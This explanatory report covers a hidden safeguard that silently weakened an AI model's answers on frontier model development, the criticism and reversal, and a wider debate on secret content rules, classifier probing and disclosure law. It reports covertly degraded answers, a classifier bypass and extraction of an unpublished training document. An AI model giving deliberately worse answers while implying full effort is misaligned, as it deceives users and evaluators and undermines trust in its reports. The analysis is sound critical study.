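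Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* gives a different account. It says researchers noticed that Fable was quietly sending some requests to a lesser model, and that the documentation did not disclose this. The claim about the documentation is wrong, since the system card described the safeguard. The claim about a lesser model is doubtful, because the original passage stated that Fable would not switch models for these requests. Engadget may have confused the hidden safeguard with the visible ones.

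*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many users on Twitter also claimed the true rate must have been far above 0.03%. But they already knew about the safeguard, and nobody seems to have published a test that identified a weakened answer.

Outsiders had only a few days to detect the safeguard and might have succeeded with more time. The best test would have compared Fable with Mythos on the same tasks, since the two share weights. Suppose Mythos solves 80% of a set of AI development tasks and the safeguard lowers Fable's rate to 60%. A tester would need about 80 tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If Fable's rate fell only to 75%, the tester would need about 1,100 per model.

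But few outsiders had access to Mythos. Without it, a tester could compare Fable's results on AI development with its results on other programming tasks, but a gap might only mean that one set of tasks was harder. General testing would be even less likely to detect the safeguard. If it affected 0.03% of requests, a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 26% chance of including any weakened answers.

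Early prototypes of the safeguard may have been easier to spot. According to Anthropic, they caused repeated reasoning failures, which led to what it calls apparent distress in the model. The launched version did not increase apparent distress compared with the model without the safeguard, so it presumably caused fewer failures.

We know about this case because Anthropic disclosed it. Another company could silently weaken answers and publish nothing, so the lack of other well-known cases is weak evidence that there are none.

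### Failures with no known cause

Ready argued that a developer who gets bad advice from Fable can't tell whether the model was confused, the problem has no solution or a hidden rule applied. Even at the rates Anthropic gave, the chance that the safeguard was responsible depends heavily on who is asking. Suppose Fable would give bad advice on 10% of hard questions without the safeguard, and the safeguard spoils every answer it affects. If it affects 0.03% of a developer's requests, the chance that it caused a particular bad answer is only 0.3%. If it affects 30%, the chance is about 81%. A developer who doesn't know which group they belong to can't tell whether to rewrite the question or look for another model.

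It was also unclear what the rule covered. Ready runs a small travel website and trained some of its search and ranking models. Small companies now use techniques that only AI laboratories used a few years ago, so a classifier for "frontier" work could plausibly flag them by mistake. Users can report such a mistake if they see a refusal, but they may not notice that an answer has been weakened.

Critics also worried about academic benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests models on command-line tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. In 20.9% of Fable's attempts, a visible safeguard intervened and Opus took over for the rest of the task. If the safeguard were invisible, an evaluator would not know how often it had intervened.

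If those attempts had scored as well as Opus usually does, and the others as well as Mythos, Fable's average would have been 86.9% (0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7). Its actual score was 2.6 points lower. Perhaps switching models mid-task hurts performance, or the tasks that trigger the classifiers are harder. An evaluator can investigate by examining the flagged attempts separately. If the safeguards had been invisible, the evaluator would have seen only the 84.3% and might have concluded that the underlying model was weaker than it is.

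The hidden safeguard would have particularly distorted evaluations of how much a model could speed up AI development. Researchers have to run these evaluations with AI development tasks, which Anthropic was targeting. Tests of the public model could therefore have understated an ability that safety researchers especially want to measure.

Other objections were about trust and power. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would also be true of a visible restriction. Others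 would have accepted an open refusal. One was a Reddit user quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model*, who compared the hidden version to taking customers' money and poisoning their code.

Mowshowitz was more sympathetic to Anthropic's aims but thought the hidden design did more harm than a much broader visible one would have. He argued that it is worse for users to suspect sabotage in 3% of their requests than to be openly given a weaker model in 0.3%. The percentages are illustrative, but a hidden safeguard can affect even users whose answers it never changes, because they may suspect that it did.

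### Why Anthropic hid it

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives Anthropic's explanation: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Making them robust takes time, whereas an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target. This let Anthropic release Fable quickly and, it said, with very few false positives.

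When a fallback is visible, a user can tell which side of the filter's boundary a request fell on. Someone with bad intentions can use that information to look for requests that just get through. To compensate, the provider can make the filter broader, so that requests near the boundary are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this extra breadth a "safety margin" and reports that Fable's cybersecurity margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. But a broader filter also blocks the ordinary requests inside the margin. If users can't see the verdicts, the provider can set the boundary closer to the requests it wants to stop.

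Hiding the verdict makes probing harder but still possible. A company that trains AI models can run the code Fable writes and measure how well it works. In the earlier example, detecting a drop from 80% to 60% took about 80 tasks per model, whereas a visible fallback reveals the verdict on a request immediately. Independent auditors would need to do the same extra testing, usually with far less money than a rival AI company.

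### The reversal

Anthropic changed course on 10 June, the day after the release. It apologized and told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests about frontier model development would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

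The restriction itself remained. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic also justified the restriction as a way to avoid helping foreign adversaries optimize their own chips and erode the lead of the United States and its allies.

On 11 June, Anthropic revised the system card to describe the visible fallback and recorded the change in a changelog. The new version still mentions that the first safeguard modified the model's capabilities while it was running, but readers who want the original description now have to rely on other people's copies. In a note added to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert welcomed the quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

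There was little time to see how the new design worked, because on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July.

### What users and developers see now

By late 2026, flagged requests about AI development triggered the same notice and label in Claude's apps as other fallbacks. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the kinds of AI development work that can trigger a switch, including writing low-level programs for "certain non-standard chips", which the original passage did not mention. Users who turn automatic switching off can edit a blocked request or send it to another model themselves.

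Developers receive the category "frontier_llm" with a refusal and can choose whether to have another model answer. If they use Anthropic's automatic fallback, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those responses contain no new fallback marker, because no model has refused, but they still include the name of the model that answered. An evaluator who counts only the markers would miss some of the weaker model's answers.

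These notices cover interventions by classifiers. As Mowshowitz points out, AI companies also train their models in ways that suppress some answers without the user knowing, and sometimes without the companies fully understanding the effects. Outsiders can't confirm from the model's behavior that Anthropic has stopped silently altering answers, so they have to rely on Anthropic's statement that users will see a notice every time.

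### Did false positives increase?

The available evidence differs by subject:

- **Biology.** Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions, and Understanding AI found that even "What is protein?" triggered a switch. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a retrained classifier had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. If the new classifier still caught everything the old one had been right to flag, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were false positives. This safeguard was visible from the start, so the improvement shows that Anthropic could narrow a visible filter within about two months.
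- **Cybersecurity.** False positives rose when Fable returned in July. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. The reversal in June did not cause this increase.
- **Frontier model development.** Anthropic does not seem to have published a false positive rate for either the hidden or the visible version. As of September 2026, it listed this category among the three with its lowest rates, alongside biology and distillation, but a low rank doesn't show whether the rate rose after June.

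Figures for the whole model can't fill that gap. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide to the version released in September, warns developers that refusal rates are "materially higher" than on previous Claude models. That comparison covers all categories together and includes justified refusals.

Outsiders can now measure false positives on AI development by sending Fable a varied set of harmless machine learning requests and counting the "frontier_llm" refusals. As with repeated runs of one question, 299 requests without a refusal would rule out a rate above 1%. Outsiders could not do this with the hidden version because flagged requests produced no refusals.

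## Should content rules be secret?

Anthropic defended its hidden safeguard on Fable 5 by saying that people can probe a safeguard they can see. The same argument applies to content rules, because people who know a rule can adapt to it.

The case for secrecy is strongest for a list of known weaknesses. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, mentions internal guidelines that alert Claude to particular jailbreak patterns, or ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules. If Anthropic published those guidelines, attackers would learn what to try on other models. One usable answer about a nerve agent could also do more damage than thousands of needless refusals, so a provider may accept many of those refusals to prevent it.

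### When people adapt to a rule

Researchers call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books tend to do better at school. A school could therefore choose students by the number of books in their homes, but parents who heard about this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

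In their model, the school publishes a classifier, f, which accepts or rejects each applicant. An applicant with features x can change them to y at a cost of c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection is worth −1, so applicants change their features only if this gets them accepted and costs less than 2. The school wants its decisions to be right about the original x.

Suppose there are 200 families, the first with 1 book, the second with 2, and so on up to 200, and the children who will do well come from homes with at least 100. If each book costs 0.04, a family will buy up to 49 books (a total of 1.96) to get their child into the school, but not 50. The table shows how many families the school gets wrong.

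| Books required | What families believe | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | They know the rule | 49 unqualified families get in (24.5%) |
| 100 | They don't know that books matter | None |
| 149 | They know the rule | None |
| 149 | They think the requirement is 130 | 49 qualified families are turned away (24.5%) |
| 149 | They think the requirement is 160 | 11 qualified families are turned away (5.5%) |

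The first two rows are the argument for secrecy. The third shows that the school can publish its rule without making mistakes if it raises the requirement enough to offset the books that families will buy. But the 49 qualified families with 100 to 148 books then have to buy more. Anthropic's "safety margin" puts a similar burden on people who make harmless requests.

Hardt and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of cost functions, an efficient method can come as close as the designer wants to the best possible accuracy against people who know the classifier. For arbitrary cost functions, even finding a reasonably good approximation is computationally intractable. They call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can learn them from decisions, but they accept that some classifiers may need it.

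### How secrecy can backfire

The last two rows of the table illustrate a result from Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. The school raised its requirement because it expected families to respond, then kept the number secret, so they responded to a guess. If f̂ is that guess, the price of opacity is

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

which is the error rate when people respond to their guess, minus the error rate when they respond to the real rule. A positive price means that secrecy makes the classifier less accurate.

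A small misunderstanding of the requirement can have a large effect. Families who think it is 130 books are wrong only about homes with 130 to 148 books, or 9.5% of the total. But qualified families with 100 to 129 books stop buying at 130, so they fall short too. The school therefore wrongly turns away all 49 qualified families with fewer than 149 books, or 24.5% of the total.

Ghalme and colleagues proved that keeping a classifier secret increases its error rate if secrecy changes the outcome for a share of people more than twice the published classifier's error rate. Each change either corrects a mistake or creates one. Secrecy can't correct more mistakes than the published classifier made, so if it changes more than twice that many outcomes, more than half of the changes must be new mistakes.

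They also simulated loan applicants, using 20,222 records from the lending site Prosper. The applicants saw some earlier decisions, guessed the rule and adjusted details such as how much they asked to borrow. When applicants saw only a few decisions, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points, and the lender wrongly rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants. Even when they saw 4,096 decisions, secrecy raised the error rate by about 4 points. One simulated applicant would have received a loan with her true details, but nearly all her contacts had been rejected, so she changed her details and was rejected too.

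Secrecy can also help, as in the second row of the table, where the school had taken no precautions and nobody knew that books mattered. It therefore helps most when a classifier is easy to game, and only until people work out the rule.

These results don't carry over directly to chatbots. The model weights every mistake equally, which makes little sense when one mistake is an unnecessary refusal and another is help with a weapon. Chatbot users can also try again immediately, so a wrong guess harms an honest user less than it harms a loan applicant, but people with bad intentions can learn the rule faster.

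### Security without a secret design

In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that an encryption system should remain secure even if opponents know everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

The principle works for encryption because the key is a small, random and replaceable part of the system. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and knowing how the system works doesn't help an opponent guess which one is in use. If the key leaks, the owner can choose another and keep the same design.

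The closest thing a content classifier has to an encryption key is its weights, the numbers it learned in training, but they make a poor key. A well-encrypted message reveals nothing useful about the key, whereas each refusal can reveal a little about the classifier. Replacing the weights requires retraining, and a new classifier trained on the same rule would probably repeat many of the old one's mistakes. Someone with a copy of the weights could also search for those mistakes in private, while a provider can monitor and limit attempts on its own service.

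Kerckhoffs's principle therefore doesn't show that a provider can safely publish its classifier. But assuming that attackers already know how the classifier works is a good way to test it. A classifier that fails this test depends on a secret that attackers may eventually learn.

Users can sometimes extract secret documents from the model itself. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that Anthropic had used in training but not published. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Amanda Askell soon confirmed the document was real, and that the company released the full constitution in January 2026.

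The principle is easier to apply to the written rule. Knowing that a chatbot won't help with chemical weapons doesn't help anyone make them, and people who want to make them have presumably guessed that it won't.

### What users gain from knowing the rules

Published rules let people plan. A company that wants to build an app for nurses can check whether a model is supposed to discuss overdoses before spending months on development.

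Published rules also help people contest mistakes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it first asks the user to justify the business ethically. A user who gets a lecture can cite that example to show that the model broke a rule, instead of only being able to say that the answer was annoying.

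Published rules matter most for detecting political bias. When the Oversight Board found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would write protest flyers against Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping, no published policy included such a difference, so observers couldn't tell whether Anthropic had intended it. With a clear rule on political flyers, they could have told whether it was a mistake. If the rules were published with a record of revisions, observers could also compare that record with the unannounced changes that monitoring seems to have found.

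The need for such checks grows as filters improve. Guillaud (2026), in *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l’IA »*, summarizes an article in which the journalist Arthur Holland Michel warns that AI that is better at refusing to do harm will also be better at suppressing ideas that threaten only the people who write the rules. If all content rules are secret, the public can't easily check whether a filter is there to prevent harm or to protect those people.

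### Do vague rules make people censor themselves?

Perry Link's 2002 essay *The Anaconda in the Chandelier* compared censorship in China to a giant snake coiled above people's heads. The snake rarely moves, and it "feels no need to be clear about its prohibitions" (quoted in Taipei Times, 2024). The people below can't tell what would provoke it, so they avoid more than they need to. Link said the idea came from feeling uneasy in conversations with Communist Party officials.

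Similarly, eleven of the families who overestimated the school's requirement could have got in but didn't try, because they thought they would have to buy too many books.

The political scientist Margaret Roberts found in *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014) that fear matters less than this account suggests. She concluded that censorship often backfires when people notice it, while small obstacles work well because people don't recognize them as censorship. After Google stopped censoring its search results in China in 2010, the Chinese government slowed access to Google's services. Many of the young people Roberts interviewed had switched to Chinese email providers without knowing that the government was behind the delays. A few did know, and kept using Google in protest.

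Google's share of China's search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3% in 2013. The slow connections were not the only cause, because the government also blocked Google's uncensored Hong Kong search site, and some observers thought Google was already losing to Baidu. In a later review, *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020), Roberts argued that people need to be aware of censorship to resist it, and that authoritarian governments have changed their methods to reduce that awareness.

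Link's argument is about rules that people can't see clearly, and Roberts's is about enforcement that they don't notice. Roberts's seems more relevant to most chatbot users, who risk little by asking a question that the service refuses. Users in China risk more, because the 2024 standard calls for measures such as suspending those who repeatedly enter forbidden content. A visible refusal prompts people to look elsewhere, but a weakened answer may not. Telling users that a rule affected their answer therefore probably protects them more than publishing the rule's exact wording.

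Defenders of vague rules reply that precise ones are easier to exploit because they show people how far they can go. Askell and colleagues partly disagree. They write that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate, because when a model weighs each case, people can try to argue it into a different judgment. They also acknowledge that rigid rules can give bad results in unexpected situations.

Whether it is dangerous to publish a precise rule depends on what the rule only just allows. If the rule covers political criticism, people who "exploit" it are saying everything they are allowed to say. If it covers biological weapons, an answer it only just allows may still be dangerous, especially in combination with others. That risk is a good reason to keep some technical boundaries vague, but it doesn't justify secret rules about politicians.

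### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI first published the Model Spec in 2024. It separates hard rules, which users and developers can't change, from defaults, which they can. Many of its examples are deliberately difficult requests close to a boundary, which is the kind of information OpenAI would hide if it accepted the argument for secrecy. It also contains promises about OpenAI's own conduct, such as never using hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally make answers less objective.

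OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, so it doesn't cover monitoring and enforcement, and that it omits some distinctions in the company's internal policies. The Spec also usually describes behavior that OpenAI is aiming for up to three months in the future. If a model breaks a published rule, the cause may be a mistake, a separate filter or a rule that OpenAI hasn't yet trained the model to follow.

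Anthropic's constitution relies less on rules. It sets a few absolute limits and leaves the rest to Claude's judgment, which makes individual refusals harder to predict. But under the constitution, Claude should tell users when it isn't helping, even if it doesn't explain why, and it shouldn't give a deliberately worse answer while implying that it is doing its best. Less than five months after publishing the constitution, Anthropic launched a safeguard that weakened Fable's answers without telling users.

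The constitution also mentions more specific guidelines, some of which Anthropic uses in training "without broad publication". Anthropic expects most of them to be mundane and says they must be consistent with the constitution, but outsiders can't check guidelines they haven't seen. Legal scholar Yuval Shany and several co-authors complain that the section on these guidelines is "very brief and abstract" (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). Anthropic does publish its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, while other AI companies keep theirs private, according to Lawfare.

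### Does European law require an explanation?

Article 14 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online intermediaries to describe in their terms of service how they restrict content that users provide, including any algorithms they use to moderate it. Under Article 17, a hosting service, which stores information for its users, must give a user a specific statement of reasons if it removes their content or suspends their account for breaking the law or its terms. In that statement, the service must explain whether it used automated tools and how the user can appeal.

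Lawmakers wrote these duties mainly for services that carry other people's content, such as social networks, but when a chatbot retracts an answer, it removes text that its own model wrote. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is nevertheless a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and the custom versions of ChatGPT they create. Other scholars disagree, arguing that the model, not the user, produces the text.

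Lorente and Gardhouse accept that the model's answers don't count as hosted content, so even if courts adopt their view, Article 17 would cover the removal of a custom chatbot more clearly than the refusal of a question. A user who watches an answer disappear probably has no right under Article 17 to know why.

Other parts of the law will soon apply to ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated it a "very large online search engine", making it the first AI chatbot in the DSA's strictest tier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess its service's risks, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. It could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide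 turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*.

It isn't yet clear how much of the chatbot these duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that many conversations don't involve a web search. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission hasn't settled this. The designation also leaves open whether users are entitled to a statement of reasons, because lawyers disagree about whether search engines are hosting services.

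### Options between secrecy and full disclosure

A provider can publish its rules but keep the detector private, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic do. This addresses the main argument for secrecy, that disclosure helps attackers, because attackers learn more from the detector's mistakes than from the rules. Users can also plan around published rules and base complaints on them.

However, a public rule can be a poor guide to what a private detector will flag. As Guillaud notes, a model may have principles written in ordinary language, but its decisions are statistical. For example, OpenAI's policy permits neutral descriptions of violence, yet its moderation tool flagged many of them. Users who follow the written rule as they understand it can still be blocked, which puts them in the same position as the families who thought the school required 130 books. Publishing the rule also doesn't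 reveal whether the detector treats some countries or languages differently.

Giving a reason category with each refusal would help those users recognize a mistake. Anthropic already does this for developers when one of its classifiers intervenes. Labels could help attackers too, but they add less information when people can predict them. With eight equally likely categories, a label would add 3 bits of information to each refusal. But people usually know what they have asked about. If they can predict the label 90% of the time, and the other seven labels are equally likely the rest of the time, it adds only 0.75 bits on average.

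The label is most informative when it is unexpected, as when a question about a family recipe is marked "bio". An unexpected label is often a sign of a false alarm, so much of the benefit goes to people the filter blocked by mistake. For this to work, the label has to come from the component that blocked the request. An explanation written by the model is much less reliable, as the Oversight Board found when models cited rules that didn't seem to exist.

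Giving auditors confidential access addresses the worries about both gaming and bias. An auditor who can examine the detector could run thousands of paired requests that differ only in a leader's name, without showing the public where the filter is weak. This does little to help users plan, and they have to trust the auditor. Under the DSA, companies pay for their own audits, which check whether they have met their legal duties, not whether each content rule is fair.

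It also matters who the auditor works for. China's standards already call for tests of what models refuse, and companies must register their services with the government, but their keyword lists stay private. These requirements may assure officials that a service follows the state's rules, but they don't protect users from those rules. An auditor with confidential access can expose political bias only if they are independent of whoever wrote the rules and free to publish the findings.

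Finally, providers can publish error rates. Publishing them lets users see how often a filter blocks harmless requests and puts pressure on the provider to narrow it, without showing attackers which requests get through. OpenAI released a set of tests alongside its explanation of the Model Spec, with results showing how well its models follow each section. The tests use only a few examples for each rule, and OpenAI runs them on its own models, so users can learn little from them about filters in the finished product.

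A single average can also hide serious bias. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is about Taiwan, and a service wrongly refuses half of those. Those refusals add only 0.05 percentage points to its overall error rate. Only figures broken down by subject and language would reveal the problem.

A filter's error rate also means little to outsiders who don't know what the filter is supposed to block. If the rule is secret, a provider can count every refusal as correct and report no false alarms.
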